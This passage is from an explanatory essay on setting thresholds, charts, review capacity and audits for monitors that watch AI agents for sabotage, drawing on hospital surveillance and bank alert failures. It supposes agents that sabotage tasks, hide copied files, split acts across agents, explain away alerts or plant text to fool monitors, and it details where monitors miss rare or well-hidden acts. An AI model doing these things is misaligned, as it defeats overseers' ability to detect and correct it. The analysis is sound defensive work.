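With that limit, a smaller share of an AI company's alarms would be correct, because real cases are much rarer. A million innocent transcripts a week would produce 1,000 false alarms. If the monitor caught 8 real cases a week, it could raise fewer than one false alarm a week, or about one per million innocent transcripts, to keep false alarms below 10% of the total.

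A second hospital system, run by Imperial College, uses a limit meant to give each chart a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in 12 months. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, counted 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016, or about 90 a year. With charts for 122 patient groups at 154 trusts, chance alone should produce about 19 a year. Most alerts therefore had a cause other than chance, which could be bad care or a difference in patients or record-keeping.

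Cecil and colleagues followed up 204 alerts sent from 2011 to 2013. The regulator pursued 154 of them, and the trusts' own investigations found care that could be improved in 69%. In 25%, the trusts thought that failings might have affected patients' outcomes. These rates are far higher than a search for murderers could expect, partly because almost any hospital can improve its care. Without similar reviews of hospitals that had no alerts, nobody can tell how much the charts helped to find these problems. The 85 minor admissions in the polygraph programme are hard to interpret for the same reason.

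The response could also be slow, even when the statistics detected a problem quickly. The typical alert letter went out 15 weeks after a chart crossed its limit, and investigations that included a review of patients' notes typically took a year. The Mid Staffordshire trust had many alerts from mid-2007, and its managers repeatedly blamed the way staff had coded the data. The regulator opened an investigation in March 2008 and found sustained excess deaths and serious failures in how the trust was run. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it let an agent explain away alerts about its own behavior.

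### Steps that are not independent

The simple form of Wald's test multiplies likelihood ratios as if each step were independent evidence. An agent that runs into a permission error may try six similar commands, each five times more likely under sabotage. The test would give a combined ratio of 15,625. If the first attempt made the other five almost inevitable, the true ratio is still about 5, and the chance of sabotage is only 1 in 20,000.

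In principle, the fix is to score each step given everything that came before it, so that a predictable retry adds almost nothing to the total score. This requires a good model of how innocent agents behave after an error. Mistakes in that model cause false alarms, as happened when the charts underestimated how many deaths an innocent doctor with nursing home patients could have.

Mistakes in the model of sabotage affect the false-alarm rate less. If a company describes innocent work correctly but guesses wrongly how saboteurs behave, innocent runs will still rarely reach the limit, although the test may miss real sabotage. This helps companies, which have plenty of innocent traffic but no large collection of real sabotage. They can also check the limit by applying the test to whole innocent runs.

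### Linking transcripts to one source

Patient deaths can be charted by doctor because each doctor has a list of patients. Whoever monitors AI agents has to choose whether to group transcripts by model, project, user or target, and that choice can determine whether sabotage shows up on the chart at all.

The invented programme's original monitor flags 80% of sabotaged transcripts and 1% of innocent ones. Suppose all 10 of the week's sabotaged transcripts come from the same project.

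| Transcripts on the chart | Flags expected if all are innocent | Extra flags from sabotage | Extra flags in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole company, 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 8 | 0.08 |
| One team, 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 2.5 |
| One project, 100 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

The project's chart would rise steeply, while a company-wide chart would show nothing. But if the 10 transcripts came from 10 different projects, each project's chart would show at most one extra flag. A chart of all the work that involved a particular safety test might then reveal the pattern, if the company had made one.

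Agents also hand work to other agents. If one agent weakens a check and another uses the gap, neither agent's chart shows the whole act. In the published discussion of Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues' paper, Deborah Ashby raised a similar difficulty with newborn babies, who may move between several hospital units.

Hospital charts can compare a hospital trust with its own past or with other trusts. Comparing an AI agent with other agents can reveal sabotage that has been there from the start, unless all the agents are copies of a model with the same hidden aim.

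### False alarms from parallel charts

Suppose the company keeps a separate chart for each of 10,000 projects, and each chart covers 100 transcripts a week. With a limit of 8.6, each project would average at most about one false alarm a year, which could mean nearly 200 a week across all the projects.

To keep the total within review capacity, the company can set the limit by the number of scores on all its charts:

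limit = ln(scores per week / false alarms allowed per week)

For a million transcripts and 50 allowed false alarms, the limit is 9.9. Scoring every action instead produces 100 million scores a week and raises the limit to 14.5. Adding four more ways of grouping the same transcripts, each with its own charts, raises either limit by 1.6. These limits are conservative because the true number of false alarms will usually be below the number allowed.

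The formula still depends on a correct model of innocent work. If a software update makes thousands of agents produce the same odd-looking command, their charts will rise together, and reviewers could get a year's worth of false alarms in one morning. Comparing each project with other projects from the same week would remove much of this shared change.

### Frequent, occasional and single acts

A chart designed for a project in which one transcript in 10 contains sabotage adds 2.2 for each flag and subtracts 0.08 for each unflagged transcript. On such a project, its total would reach 9.9 after about 80 transcripts on average, by which time the agent would have committed about eight acts of sabotage. The chart is a more careful version of the watch list, which counted flags in the next 20 transcripts.

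The same chart would seldom catch an agent that sabotages one transcript in 100, because about 26 unflagged transcripts cancel out one flag. A chart designed for that lower rate would eventually catch the agent, but only after 3,500 to 4,000 transcripts, which would take this project most of a year. By then the agent would have committed 35 to 40 acts of sabotage. Shipman's chart had the same weakness, since many deaths had to occur before it could be used to distinguish murder from chance.

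The company doesn't have to update its charts after every transcript. According to course notes from the LTCC, a London graduate programme in mathematics, testing after groups of observations can keep most of the efficiency of testing after each one. A nightly update would add little delay when the sabotage takes months to show, but it would be far too slow for an agent that is about to delete a database.

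If an agent acts only once, there is only one transcript, so evidence can't be added up across several. A flag from the original monitor is 80 times more likely with sabotage than without it, which adds at most 4.4 to any chart, less than half the limit. Adding up evidence can still help within that transcript if the agent has to search for a file, copy it and then hide the copy, because each step may add evidence before the harm is complete.

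## Setting thresholds for one programme, with numbers

If an agent sabotages only once, only one transcript shows it. Whether anyone finds the sabotage depends on the two monitors' thresholds and on the person who reads the transcript. The invented programme needs a number for each, and all the numbers here are assumptions.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Transcripts a week, all read by stage one | 1,000,000 |
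| Sabotaged transcripts among them | 10 |
| Stage one | 90% sensitivity, 1% false positives |
| Stage two, on what stage one flags | 80% sensitivity, 0.4% false positives |
| Review places | 50 a week, at 90 minutes and $300 each |
| Share of real cases a reviewer recognises | 70% |

The first monitor is slightly more sensitive than in the earlier example and the second slightly less, so their combined sensitivity is still 72%. The false-positive rates are fairly close to those of real systems. The first stage of Anthropic's wide search escalated 1.9% of transcripts, and the blogger thezvi puts the false-positive rate of the filter in its routine monitoring at about 0.54%.

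### From a million transcripts to five catches

Stage one flags 9 of the 10 sabotaged transcripts and about 10,000 innocent ones. Stage two reduces these to 7.2 sabotaged and 40 innocent transcripts, which fit into the 50 review places. Reviewers then recognise about 5 sabotaged transcripts a week.

Of the 5 cases that escape, stage one misses 1, stage two discards 1.8 and reviewers dismiss 2.2, so the largest loss comes after both thresholds have been applied. Raising the reviewers' recognition rate from 70% to 80% would catch about 0.7 more cases a week, more than eliminating stage one's misses would add.

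A model reads stage one's flags, so loosening that stage's threshold need not add to the human review queue, but stage two then has to screen out more innocent transcripts. Suppose a threshold that flags 2% of innocent transcripts raises stage one's sensitivity to 94%. Stage two now receives 20,000 innocent transcripts and can wrongly flag only 0.2% of them without lengthening the queue. If meeting that limit lowers stage two's sensitivity from 80% to 75%, the two stages together catch 70.5% of sabotage, slightly less than before. The company should therefore choose the two thresholds together. It can run both stages on the same synthetic attacks and innocent transcripts, then pick the pair of thresholds that catches the most attacks while producing about 40 false flags a week.

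### When both stages make the same mistakes

If the operator measured stage two's 0.4% on ordinary innocent work, that figure is probably too low, because the innocent transcripts that reach stage two are the ones that most resemble sabotage. Suppose stage two wrongly passes 2% of them.

| Each week | Stage two passes 0.4% | Stage two passes 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Flags after stage one | 9 real, 10,000 innocent | 9 real, 10,000 innocent |
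| Flags after stage two | 7.2 real, 40 innocent | 7.2 real, 200 innocent |
| Flags people read | 7.2 real, 40 innocent | 1.7 real, 48 innocent |
| Sabotage recognised | 5.0 | 1.2 |

The last column assumes that reviewers draw 50 of the 207 flags at random. The company would do better to tighten stage two until it passes about 45 innocent transcripts. Even if that cut stage two's sensitivity from 80% to 50%, reviewers would see 4.5 real cases and recognise 3.2. Alternatively, the company could keep the current threshold and review all 207 flags, paying about $47,000 a week for the 157 extra reviews. Reviewers would then recognise 5.0 cases, at about $25,000 for each case that the stricter threshold would have missed.

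*Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools that test computer systems by attacking them, shows how much the independence assumption matters. In its example, 5% of findings are real, and adding a second judge raises the share of flags that are correct from 14% to 57% if the two judges err independently. But two prompts to the same model are "one detector with extra latency". A transcript could also contain text addressed to the monitors, which might fool both at once.

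Large overlaps in errors do occur. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared cheap classifiers with language models on 5,003 grading decisions that people had also made. When one classifier, Jev, was confident but wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. Passing Jev's uncertain decisions to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. However, grades for essays and chatbot replies are partly a matter of taste, so some of the shared errors may be cases where the human graders were unusual.

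However, *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) had five models look for attacks in security logs and found that most models rarely raised the same false alarms as one another. In one set of 37 distinct false alarms, only one came from two models and none came from more. Overlap is probably higher in two-stage screening, because a log has many harmless entries that a model could wrongly pick, whereas stage two is asked directly about the transcript that stage one picked.

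The same experiment suggests a possible remedy. False alarms overlapped very little when the models received the same events in two different formats. A company could similarly give the second stage different information from the first, such as the commands without the agent's reasoning. It should also check whether its two models share a base architecture, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that errors overlapped more between models that did.

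### Dividing the 50 places by stakes

When 207 flags compete for 50 places, the most suspicious flags are not always the ones most worth reading. Suppose 37 of them come from high-stakes work, such as safety research or agents that can reach the files of an unreleased model. Catching sabotage there averts $100 million of harm on average, compared with $10 million for the other 170 flags. Then

harm averted per review = q × h × B

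where q is the chance that the flag is real, h is the chance that the reviewer recognises it, and B is the harm a catch averts. Places should go to the flags with the highest product. When the last place in each queue averts the same expected harm, the company can't gain by moving a place from one queue to the other.

The chances in the next table are invented but add up to the 7.2 real cases.

| Flags in order of suspicion | High-stakes: chance real | High-stakes: harm averted per review | Ordinary: chance real | Ordinary: harm averted per review |
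|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 8% | $5.6 million | 20% | $1.4 million |
| 11–20 | 3% | $2.1 million | 12% | $840,000 |
| 21–30 | 0.8% | $560,000 | 8% | $560,000 |
| 31–40 | 0.2% (only 7 flags) | $140,000 | 5% | $350,000 |
| 41–50 | None | None | 3% | $210,000 |
| 51–170 | None | None | 1% | $70,000 |

The top 20 flags in each queue take 40 places. The other ten places avert the same expected harm in either queue, so an even split of 25 and 25 is as good as any. Reviewers then open high-stakes flags with a 0.8% chance of being real, even though they leave ordinary flags with a 5% chance unread. This split averts an expected $105 million of harm a week. Ranking all the flags by chance alone would catch slightly more sabotage, 3.7 cases instead of 3.3, but would avert only $87.5 million.

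The two queues need very different thresholds. If 50,000 of the million transcripts are high-stakes, 25 places in each queue allow a false-positive rate of about 0.05% for high-stakes transcripts and 0.0026% for the rest. Gao notes that a company can set separate false-alarm limits for different kinds of work, but several groups in Gao's test had too few cases to try this. The invented programme has enough traffic to collect the clean cases needed to set both limits in under a day.

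The $100 million figure is a guess, but the division is not very sensitive to it. Halving it would only give the ten tied places to ordinary traffic. The figure would have to exceed about $600 million to justify opening all 37 high-stakes flags.

Some flags may not need human review. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, recommends handling low-risk, reversible actions automatically and keeping human review for actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to do serious harm.

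### A queue that receives 60 cases a week

If a software update raises the number of flags to 60 a week and reviewers can still read only 50, the backlog grows by 10 every week. After a year, 520 flags are waiting, so a new flag at the back of the queue waits more than 10 weeks. After two years the wait is about 21 weeks, and it keeps growing.

Reading the most suspicious flags first protects the urgent cases but does not shorten the queue. Reviewers will never reach one flag in six, so the programme's effective threshold is stricter than its official one. Tightening the official threshold to match would lose no reviews and would make the effective threshold visible. Reading flags in order of arrival is worse, because the most suspicious flag then waits as long as the least suspicious.

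The average needs to be somewhat below 50 flags a week. If the base case's 47 flags a week arrive independently, about a third of weeks will bring more than 50, though the average backlog will stay below nine flags. With an average of 49.5 flags a week, the average backlog would be close to a full week's work.

Reviewers could also fit in 60 flags by spending 75 minutes on each instead of 90. Naito (2026) writes in *Flow-by-Flow* that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' time. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that examiners searched less and granted more patents after promotions that gave them fewer hours per application, and that those patents were less likely to be valid.

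A formal model in *Queue & AI* (2026) supports a stricter threshold instead. Time spent on one case delays all the others, so the best rule is to review only cases above a certain risk, and to raise that threshold as the queue gets more congested. But a company can set the threshold too high. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) shows that when capacity is limited, a high threshold leaves some of it unused, while a low one lets less valuable cases crowd out better ones.

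Reid and colleagues say that when the load exceeds the limit, the system should slow the work down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. A cancer-screening programme can't pause its work in the same way, because tumours can grow during the delay.

### What audits of unflagged transcripts can show

Ten random audits a week make 520 a year. If a share p of unflagged transcripts contains sabotage, the chance that n random audits all find none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients.

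For 520 clean audits, the limit is about 0.6%. That is nearly 600 times the assumed base rate and is consistent with about 5,800 missed cases a week. If auditors recognise only 70% of sabotage, the limit rises to 0.8%. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean audits, or 577 years' worth at 520 a year. A model could read that many at $1 each, but it would be a third monitor and would also miss some sabotage.

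A cautious upper limit can also backfire when someone uses it as an estimate in a later decision, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. A company that put 5,800 missed cases a week into the cost rule would conclude that it should spend almost all its effort reading transcripts. Winkler and colleagues recommend combining new data with existing knowledge. If the company's existing evidence for a rate of 1 in 100,000 carries about as much weight as 100,000 transcripts, 520 clean audits lower the estimate by only about 0.5%.

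Random audits are better at finding common faults than rare ones. If 1% of unflagged transcripts had a problem that auditors could recognise, 520 audits would almost certainly include one. Concentrating the audits on a small, dangerous category also makes the result more useful. In a category with 10,000 transcripts a week, the same 0.6% limit allows about 58 missed cases instead of 5,800.

A company can learn more about its threshold by auditing cases just below it. U.S. Bank did this with its software for flagging possible money laundering. According to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, investigators sampled alerts just below the cut-offs. In November 2011, bank staff concluded that over the previous year half of these alerts had led to a report of suspicious activity, which was clear evidence that the cut-offs were too high.

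Sabotage is far too rare to produce a result like that. But if 2% of the transcripts just below the invented programme's threshold were real sabotage, 520 audits a year there would include about 10 cases. Random audits would include one about every 700 years.

| 520 checks a year | Real sabotage included | What they test | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random unflagged transcripts | 0.0015 cases | Whether a fault is common | Anything rare |
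| Transcripts just below the threshold | About 10 cases, if 2% are real | Whether the threshold is too strict | Sabotage with a low score |
| Synthetic attacks | None | How much the monitors and reviewers catch | Attacks nobody thought to construct |

An agent that hides its sabotage well may get the lowest possible score, far below the threshold. Synthetic attacks can test for this, but GovAI stresses that they must resemble what a real saboteur would do. Reid and colleagues suggest another check, in which experts take ample time to examine old cases and the company compares their findings with what ordinary reviewers found under their usual workload. This would test the assumed 70%, although it can't reveal sabotage that the experts also miss.

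Audits use review places too. If ten of the 50 went to random audits, reviewers would have 40 places for 47 flags. Dropping seven flags at random would lose about 40 catches a year, and the random audits would have almost no chance of finding sabotage. Dropping the seven least suspicious flags would lose fewer catches. With so few places, most of the checks should be synthetic attacks and audits just below the threshold, with a few random audits.

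### Capacity first or risk first

Researchers and regulators disagree about where to start. Pramod and colleagues start from review capacity. Greenblatt and colleagues did the same in earlier research on AI control, allowing humans to review 2% of an agent's runs. In the invented programme, 2% would be 20,000 transcripts a week.

Starting from capacity makes sense because a flag is useless if nobody reads it. The company can also apply this rule today, without knowing how common sabotage is or how much harm it would do. The rule's weakness is that the number 50 came from a staffing decision, and the rule gives no way to tell whether that decision was sensible.

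This went badly at U.S. Bank. From at least 2009 until 2014, the bank capped the number of alerts, which let it employ fewer investigators. In 2012 it had $340 billion in assets and 30 investigators. An employee noted that the number of alerts they worked on was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". Some staff wanted to lower the thresholds after the audits, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the audits instead. A later search of part of the period led to more than 2,000 late reports on transactions worth over $700 million. FinCEN announced a $185 million penalty against the bank and later fined a former executive $450,000.

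A less obvious rule at the bank did similar damage. Once an account had triggered an alert, the software's queries raised no new alerts on it for 90 days, however suspicious the activity. A limited review of three queries found that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 useful alerts. An AI company could make the same mistake by ignoring repeat flags from the same project.

US bank regulators expect banks to assign enough staff for their risks and transaction volume, according to *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, guidance from the regulators' joint council, the FFIEC. New York went further in a 2015 proposal, which would have forbidden banks to use a lack of resources for reviewing alerts as a reason to change their monitoring, as the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel (2015) reported. The final rule dropped that ban, according to Skadden's *NYDFS Finalizes Rule to Regulate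 Transaction Monitoring, Filtering* (2016). A strict ban would have been hard to follow, since a bank with a sudden surge of false alerts might have had no lawful way to correct a bad threshold.

Suppose the invented programme starts from the risk it can accept, and tolerates four missed cases a week instead of five. Reviewers recognise 70% of the real cases they see, so between 8 and 9 of the 10 real cases must reach them. Stage two would then need a sensitivity of 95%. If that raises its false-positive rate to 5%, about 510 flags a week will reach reviewers, enough work for 19 people instead of two. The 460 extra reviews cost about $138,000 a week, or roughly $145,000 for each extra case caught, which is worth spending only if each catch averts more than that in losses.

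But adding reviewers can't bring missed cases below three a week, because reviewers working as before would miss that many even if they read all million transcripts. If the company could tolerate only two, it would need better reviewers, monitors that block harmful actions, or less risky work for its agents.

Hiring may also fail to keep up with growth. Naito shows that if the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year and staff by a fixed number, the workload always eventually exceeds what the staff can handle. At 30% growth a year, doubling capacity delays that point by only 2.6 years. Naito's argument concerns patent offices, courts and journals, which cannot control how much people submit, whereas an AI company can limit its own agents. In August 2026 Anthropic kept some high-risk training environments paused until staff could review them, which reduced the work to what reviewers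 could handle.

The company should set this week's threshold by capacity, because it cannot hire 17 people in that time. But it should start from risk when deciding how much capacity to have, and U.S. Bank's experience suggests that someone who does not manage the monitoring budget should make that decision. Several signs should prompt the company to reconsider the threshold or the capacity.

| Sign | Probable cause | Response |
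|---|---|---|
| Flags average 60 a week for a month | Innocent work or the monitor has changed | Tighten the threshold, then retest with synthetic attacks |
| Reviewers regularly have places left | The threshold is too strict | Loosen it |
| Reviewers spend less time per flag and miss more planted attacks | The workload is too heavy | Send them fewer flags or add reviewers |
| Audits just below the threshold find as much sabotage as reviews just above it | Capacity is cutting off useful reviews | Keep the threshold for now and add places |
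| Fewer synthetic attacks reach reviewers | The monitors have become worse at recognising sabotage | Repair or replace the monitor, and loosen the threshold if there is room |
| Agents gain access to more sensitive systems | A missed case could do more harm | Move places to that work and recalculate capacity |

With an average of 47 flags a week, chance alone would produce 60 or more about once every 25 weeks, so a single week that high is not a warning sign. Four such weeks in a row are very unlikely to be chance.

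A single confirmed case of sabotage, however, justifies an immediate change. If it raises the chance of sabotage in the project's 100 other transcripts from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, each is as likely to contain sabotage as the lowest-ranked ordinary flags in the earlier table. Reading all 100 would fill every review slot for two weeks, so the company should bring in extra reviewers rather than leave the other flags from that period unread.
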